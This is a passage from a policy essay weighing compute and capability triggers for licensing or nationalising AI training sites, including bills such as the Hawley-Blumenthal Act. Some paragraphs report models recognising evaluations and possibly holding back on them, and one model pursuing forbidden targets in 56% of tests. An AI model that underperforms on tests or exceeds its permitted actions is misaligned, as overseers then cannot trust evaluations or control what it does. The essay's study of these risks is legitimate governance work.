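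For CB-2, Anthropic relied mainly on red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from a model. The experts found that Opus 5.5 had the same weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Opus 5.5 struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented scientific papers because it relied on their abstracts, and made errors that a user without expertise in the field would not notice. Anthropic concluded that the model could not stand in for scarce experts, but still restricted access to some of its biological research abilities.

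Anthropic had found an earlier model, Mythos 5, harder to judge. It concluded that the model did not reach CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A few experts' opinions could decide a case this close.

Anthropic has a more numerical test for the automation of AI research. It expects a model able to replace its research staff to score 85% on problems that its engineers had solved in their own work. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8%. The 85% threshold is an opinion about what such a model would score, but with it outsiders can know in advance what result would count.

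The developers' practice also shows how much the standard of proof matters. A law that applied when a company could not rule out a capability would have covered Astra 25 days earlier than one that required a finding that the model had it. Under the lower standard, Mythos 5 might also have triggered a rule set at CB-2. The lower standard would also produce more false alarms, which would be serious errors if the consequence were state ownership.

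### Results that come after training

A model test comes after training, when an employee or intruder can already copy the weights. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of GPT-4 fits on a single hard drive. If the state took over the building after a test, it would not recover any copy already taken.

Developers can get some warning by testing during training. OpenAI warned about Astra almost four weeks before release and postponed a large reinforcement-learning run for future versions until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes strengthening monitoring and containment at every stage of training, because developing and testing a model with such capabilities carries its own risks.

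The schedule of these tests affects how soon a developer finds a new capability. If a developer tests at every doubling of training compute, the last tests in a 90-day run come at about days 11, 22, 45 and 90. A capability that appeared on day 50 could go unnoticed for 40 days. With tests every nine days, the developer would find it by day 54. But a half-trained model can do much worse than it will after post-training, so testers would have to give each intermediate version some post-training to get informative results.

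Developers can also train a series of smaller models and extend the trend to predict what a larger one can do, though a practical skill may not follow the trend, as with GPT-3's arithmetic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the danger from the company's own models, lists the possibility that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale as one of the limits of its analysis of misaligned behaviour.

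A facility test avoids the delay because the agency can apply it before training begins. However, the agency must first estimate how much compute the capability requires, and the best evidence for that is a model that already has the capability. In 1946 the government had already built atomic bombs and knew how much material they took. An AI agency would not know how much compute a capability took if no model had yet shown it. The agency could apply the test with some confidence to the second site to reach a capability, but it would have to rely on forecasts to catch the first.

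### Tests that are too easy or too obvious

Capability tests can stop being informative when models get nearly everything right. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR warned in May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours.

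A test with a ceiling can still serve as a trigger if the legal threshold is well below it. METR's tasks could support a rule that applied at a horizon of eight hours, but not one that applied at 40. A perfect score is good evidence that a model has the tested skill, but it doesn't help a developer prove that the model lacks a more advanced one. thezvi complains that Anthropic's tests of autonomy are "fully saturated", which leaves the company to rely on impressions. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on Anthropic's engineering test, so that test can still measure improvement, and OpenAI's set of 20 recent flaws shows that a developer can replace a saturated test within months. But 20 problems are a small sample, and an agency would need a steady supply of new ones that no model had seen.

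Models may also recognise when they are being tested. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that this model could often distinguish tests from real use, even when it did not mention doing so. He agrees with the company that this had not yet distorted the results much, but predicts that later models will get better at recognising tests and mention it less. A model's written reasoning would then reveal less about what it had noticed.

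This weakness affects some findings much more than others. A model cannot fake a working attack on a browser, so the finding that Astra can build one stands whether or not it recognised the test. A low score is less reliable, because a model that recognised the test might hold back. Findings about behaviour are also less reliable. When OpenAI gave its models tempting but forbidden targets, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went after them in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Astra's result could mean either that it behaves well or that it recognised the test.

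Testers can reduce the risk that a model holds back on a test by training it on the task first and by comparing its test results with its performance in ordinary use. They should also remove its safeguards, as Anthropic did for its weapons tests on Opus 5.5, since someone who stole the weights could train the refusals away.

Nobody can test every model this thoroughly. Anthropic used only automated tests to measure the weapons-related abilities of its small model Claude Haiku 5.5, because the model was not at the frontier. Haiku 5.5 still did better than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on one part of one test, which involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences. It struggled to turn the predictions into new designs, so Anthropic had good reason to rank it lower overall. But an agency that tested only the models trained with the most compute could miss a small one with an unusual strength in a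 dangerous subject.

### Evidence in the developer's hands

The developer holds most of the evidence for a model test and has the most to lose from the result. Developers also write and revise the definitions. Anthropic's CB-2 level was based on help to moderately resourced teams with expert support. Version 3.3 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy changed it to require that a model replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a tracker of company policies. The new wording may well be easier to test, but it also appears to set a higher bar. Under a capability-based law, the legislature or the agency would have to control the definition.

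Outside testing is a partial answer. OpenAI promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) lists METR and the firm Frontier Design among those that tested the model before release. Anthropic reports that METR's results agreed with its finding on AI research, but its summary cites no outside organisation to support its finding on new weapons.

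Outside evaluators may still depend on the developer for information. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it used its own measurements, other public evidence, and non-public material from Anthropic. Such access is much better than none, but the reviewer cannot easily tell what the company has left out, and the company can withdraw voluntary access.

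OpenAI announced its finding about Astra even though this invited scrutiny and the designation delayed its product by some weeks. But it kept the model, the chips and the customers. If the same finding had transferred its largest site to the state, its managers would have had a strong reason to test less thoroughly or to stop training just short of the threshold. Its disclosure therefore may not show that developers would report dangerous capabilities honestly when they could lose a site. An agency would need its own testers with full access to the weights, training records that the company could not alter, and penalties for concealment severe enough to outweigh the loss of a site.

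The facility test depends less on the developer's cooperation than the model test does. Inspectors can count the chips themselves, and a model's poor test score doesn't affect their measurement of the facility's computing power. But they must compare that computing power with the amount a capability needs, and estimating that amount requires knowing the best available method.

### Secret algorithms and the facility test

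The Commission of 1946 was in a good position to know the best way to produce fissionable material because it owned the main plants. Congress also directed it to require regular reports on any production in private research and to inspect that work frequently. The Act barred patents on inventions useful only for producing such material and revoked existing ones, with compensation, so private firms had little commercial reason to develop their own production processes.

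An AI agency would start with much less knowledge. Companies discover many of the best training methods and keep them secret because they are valuable. Suppose the best public method needs 10^26 FLOP to produce a dangerous capability. With a 90-day limit on training time, the agency would set its cutoff at 32,500 H100s. An operator with an unpublished method five times as efficient could do the same work with 6,500. A site with 10,000 chips would then be well below the cutoff but large enough to produce the capability.

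The agency could require every operator to disclose its methods in confidence. Disclosure would help most at large companies, where inspectors could check the descriptions against the code and training records. A small laboratory below the cutoff may hold the most important secret, but disclosure would help least there, and the law might not otherwise cover it. Operators would also worry about leaks to competitors, including the state's own laboratory.

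The agency can use finished models to check its estimate of how much compute a capability requires. If an operator reports a model's training compute and the agency tests what the model can do, the reported figure sets an upper limit on that requirement. Each model test would therefore improve the facility test. The true requirement may be lower, because another operator may have a better method but not yet have finished a model with it. The agency could divide its estimate by a safety factor, but a factor of five would cover many sites whose operators had no such method.

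A state that owned the largest clusters would probably discover some of the best methods itself, and the agency could base its estimates on those. But private operators who did not know these methods would then lose sites that were harmless in their hands. And if the agency suddenly cut its published estimate from 32,500 chips to 6,500, every competitor and foreign government would learn that a fivefold improvement existed and was worth looking for. The agency could keep the estimate confidential and rule on each site separately, but then a company could spend billions on a building before finding out whether it was allowed to own it.

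## Choosing a trigger for ownership and for licensing

Suppose a country has three private sites on the day its law takes effect. The large site has a peak of 10^21 FLOP/s, the medium site 3 × 10^19 and the small site 10^18, or about a million, 30,000 and 1,000 H100 chips. The cutoff is 10^20 FLOP/s. Training a model with the capability that worries lawmakers takes 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 90 days at 40% utilisation for a site exactly at the cutoff. None of the owners adds or replaces chips over the next two years.

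### The same sites under different triggers

On the first day, every trigger covers only the large site. The table shows what each one covers two years later.

| Trigger | Where coverage begins, in FLOP/s | Large site | Medium site | Small site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cutoff | 10^20 | Yes | No | No |
| Cutoff falling 3× a year | 1.1 × 10^19 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cutoff falling 10× a year | 10^18 | Yes | Yes | Exactly on the line |
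| Facility test, if the true catch-up rate is 3× | 1.1 × 10^19 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Facility test, if the true catch-up rate is 10× | 10^18 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The fixed cutoff still exempts the medium site even after its operator becomes able to train the model in 90 days, which takes about six months at a catch-up rate of 10×, or 13 months at 3×. A cutoff that rose 4× a year with the largest clusters would do worse, because it would reach 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP/s after two years and no longer cover even the large site.

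The falling cutoff shrinks at the catch-up rate that lawmakers assumed, while the cutoff implied by the facility test shrinks at the true rate. The two agree if lawmakers guess correctly, so they differ mainly in who makes the estimate and when.

A falling cutoff requires legislators to estimate the yearly rate of algorithmic progress before the law takes effect, while a facility test requires an agency to estimate how much computing a capability needs each time it makes a decision. If legislators assume 3× a year and the true rate is 10×, their cutoff is 11 times too high after two years, and the small site is exempt even though it can produce the model. If they assume 10× and the true rate is 3×, the law covers the small site when it would still need 1,000 days to produce the model. An agency can also be wrong by a factor of three or more, but its error does not grow automatically, and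 it can correct the estimate when new evidence appears. However, a facility test gives owners less notice of what the law will cover.

### What each mistake costs

When the state takes over a harmless site, it has to compensate the owner. The chips at the medium site alone are worth about $900 million at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues use. The state also loses whatever the previous owner would have tried there, and compensation does not make up for that loss. The R Street Institute's argument that competing firms discover which ideas work applies here. The takeover would also be hard to reverse.

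A needless licence costs much less than needless state ownership, and the agency can amend its conditions or drop the requirement at the next review. Slow approval can still be expensive. At $1.80 an hour for each H100, every 90 days the medium site sits idle waiting for approval wastes about $120 million of computing.

Missing a capable site costs the same under either policy, because a private operator trains the model with neither a state manager nor an inspector present. A simple rule combines these costs. Let p be the probability that a site can produce the capability, W the cost of intervening at a harmless site, and M the harm that intervention prevents at a capable one. Intervention is worthwhile if

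p > W / (W + M)

Suppose, for illustration, that M is $10 billion, wrongly taking the medium site costs $1 billion, and a needless licence costs $20 million. Licensing is then worthwhile once the chance that the site is capable reaches 0.2%, and ownership once it reaches 9%.

Even that comparison favours ownership too much, because it assumes the alternative is to do nothing. If a licence would prevent 90% of the harm, ownership prevents only the remaining $1 billion, and the government should be about 50% sure before it takes the site. A catastrophe costing trillions would justify ownership at a much lower probability, but only if state managers would prevent a meaningful share of the harm that licence conditions could not.

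Licensing can therefore use a trigger that relies on an uncertain estimate, such as a facility test, a falling cutoff or a finding that a developer cannot rule out a capability, but ownership needs stronger evidence. The large site could produce the model on the first day even if the agency had underestimated the required computing by a factor of ten. The medium site has only 2.7 times the capacity it needs after two years at a catch-up rate of 3×, so an ordinary error in the estimate could make a takeover pointless.

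### A filter, an evaluation and two lines

A government could combine the triggers by using computing to select sites or models and test results to decide the consequence. Heim and Koessler recommend this sequence for models, using evaluations to help choose safeguards. For sites, an operator above a low cutoff would need a licence and have to submit its models for testing. The government could add conditions to the licence based on the results, and could consider taking ownership of the site only if tests confirmed a dangerous capability.

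The government would also need the power to stop work immediately in an emergency. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in June 2026, would give the Secretary of Commerce this power. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey of pending bills by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that the Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The government would not have to buy anything, and it could lift the order if the danger turned out to be exaggerated.

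The filter must be low, because nobody tests what falls below it. This suggests a second combination, with a high fixed line for ownership and a lower, falling line for licensing. Suppose the state owns training sites above 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s, reviews the licensing line every year, and puts each change into effect six months later. At a catch-up rate of 10×, the licensing line needs a margin of about 32-fold, so it starts near 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

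The state would own the large site and license the medium one from the first day. After 18 months, the licensing line would fall to about 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s and cover the small site, six months before that site could produce the model. The ownership line would stay fixed, so the state would not have to buy ever smaller sites as algorithms improved. Companies might still build just below the ownership line, but inspectors would be present at those sites. The main difficulty is that the licensing line would by then cover sites with about 320 H100s, which are numerous and may be hard to find.

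### Triggers on the developer

Lawmakers could also regulate the company instead of the site. Dean Ball, the critic of facility thresholds, developed this idea with Ketan Ramakrishnan in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Lawmakers could change the figure or count only spending on computing.

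Ball and Ramakrishnan's case rests partly on how hard it is to define a model's training compute. If a company uses a large, regulated model to discover a better architecture and then trains a new model with fewer operations than the legal threshold, regulators would have to decide whether the first model's role in the design makes the new one regulated too. They would also have to decide whether to count failed runs and how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. A company's annual spending raises fewer such questions, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the leading companies to change more slowly than their models do.

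Some dangers also come from a company's conduct more than from any one model. If a developer fails to protect an algorithmic secret, a foreign government could steal it and train its own powerful model. An employee might sabotage the systems that monitor safety. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks, which US law often regulates as whole firms because a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. By contrast, regulators approve medicines one at a time because a drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

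At the same rental price as before, a year of computing costs about $16 billion at the large site, $480 million at the medium one and $16 million at the small one, so only the large site puts its operator over the $1 billion threshold by itself. A company with four medium sites would also cross it, even though each site is below the 10^20 cutoff, so the trigger deals well with training spread over several buildings. But it would probably miss the operator of the small site after two years at 10×, when that site could produce the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan are mainly concerned with new risks at the frontier, which they expect to come from a few rich companies. Their trigger is better suited to addressing those risks than to keeping an existing capability out of private hands.

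Illinois bases its trigger on both training compute and company revenue. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, passed as Senate Bill 315, requires anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish basic information about it and report serious safety incidents. Heavier duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 2028, these larger developers need a yearly independent audit. From January 2027, they may not develop, deploy or operate such a model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file. This disclosure requirement is closer to registration than to licensing, since the condition is a filing and a fee.

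The revenue test spares small companies but does not address falling compute requirements. A rich company that reaches a dangerous capability with 10^25 operations has no duties under the Act, because a company must exceed both the compute and revenue figures. A test that applied above either figure would cover that company, but also many large firms that train only harmless models. The revenue test can also miss a well-funded laboratory that has no product to sell.

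The Act does close one gap by counting the operations in the original training run as well as those in any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that a developer applies to an existing model. A small site that modified a very large downloaded model could therefore exceed 10^26 operations, even if it performed few of them itself. The definition does not mention distillation, so a developer that trained a new model on a stronger model's answers might not have to count the stronger model's compute.

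California and New York use the same revenue figure, according to the law firm Skadden's summary *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), but New York also requires more than $100 million in computing costs. Such a cost test raises the compute threshold as computing gets cheaper, as Ball explained in Hyperdimensional about a similar clause in an earlier California bill.

A trigger on the developer has a clear advantage for licensing, because a licence can cover how the company guards its methods at every site. It is less suitable for ownership, because once a company crosses a spending threshold, the government still has to decide whether to take one building, all of its sites or the company itself.

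### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. Unusually for an American bill, it mentions nationalisation, but it does not order it and sets no cutoff for sites.

The bill covers AI systems trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The Secretary of Energy may propose a new definition, such as a lower number or one based on capabilities, but it takes effect only after Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. That would need almost the same political agreement as a new law. At a catch-up rate of 10× a year, a two-year delay would leave the threshold 100 times too high for a capability that needed 10^26 operations at the start. The Center for Data Innovation proposes that Congress direct the federal Center for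 AI Standards and Innovation to develop a definition that is based on relevant capabilities and changes over time.

Within 90 days of enactment, the Department of Energy would have to set up a programme to test covered systems. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. The tests would include attempts by skilled attackers to defeat a system's safeguards. A developer that did not cooperate could not release its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

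The bill requires developers to cooperate with the programme in order to release a system, but it sets no score that the system must achieve. A developer could take part, receive an alarming report and still release the system, unless another law prevented it. The programme therefore selects systems for evaluation but does not license them.

The bill would require the Secretary to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and to update it every year. The plan would include recommendations on licensing, proposals for monitoring computing hardware and ways to keep the rules effective as algorithms become more efficient. The programme would also develop options, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. The bill defines superintelligence by what a system can do, including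 matching or exceeding people at most intellectual tasks and potentially changing itself in ways that could escape human control.

This division reflects the harm that a mistake at each step could do. Developers must submit to testing if they pass a fixed compute threshold, while nationalisation is considered only if there is evidence of an extreme capability, and Congress would still have to act. The bill leaves open whether the state would take the sites, the models or the companies. It would also miss evidence from efficient models as compute requirements fall, because a model trained with 10^25 operations would not enter the programme.

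Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The department would have to test many more large models each year, but it would miss the small ones that show how far the compute requirement has fallen. Congress could correct this by letting the department choose some models below the threshold to test.

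MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a supporter's analysis, nonetheless welcomes the bill as an institutional foundation for later oversight. That seems to be the bill's main value, since a department that had tested dozens of models would be much better placed to run a facility test.

The bill has made little progress. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation the day it was introduced, and Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, still listed that referral as the latest action in June 2026. In September 2026 the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote, citing attacks by groups of AI agents on public websites. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the Speaker of the House had signalled no action on AI before the November elections.

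Those elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress begins, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs. The FRONTIER Act faces the same deadline, and one of its two main backers was already rewriting it.

### Methods and weights leave the building

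Wherever the cutoff is set, a rule about sites cannot stop methods and model weights from leaving them. The state can own a building and count its chips, but researchers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs, and a thief can copy the weights onto a hard drive. Even if the state owned every large site, its best methods could reach private operators within months. Counting all of an operator's sites together to catch training runs split between them would not prevent this, because ideas also move between operators.

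*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues in reply that the first developers can use the time before a capability spreads to understand the dangers and prepare defences. Judging by the evidence on catching up, a tenfold advantage in computing gives them about a year, and perhaps only six months. That much time helps more against software attacks than against biological ones.

The reply is a convincing reason to control the largest sites, but it does not show that the state should own them. The lead comes from having more computing and keeping the results secret, and a private licensee can do both. A licence could require the operator to protect its methods and weights, give government testers early access and delay release while others prepare. If the state owned the large site, the computing would cost the public about $1.3 billion a month at the rental price used above,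 less whatever the state earned or saved by using it. In return, the state's laboratory would be the only one with the new capability for some months, and a single departing researcher or stolen hard drive could end that lead early.
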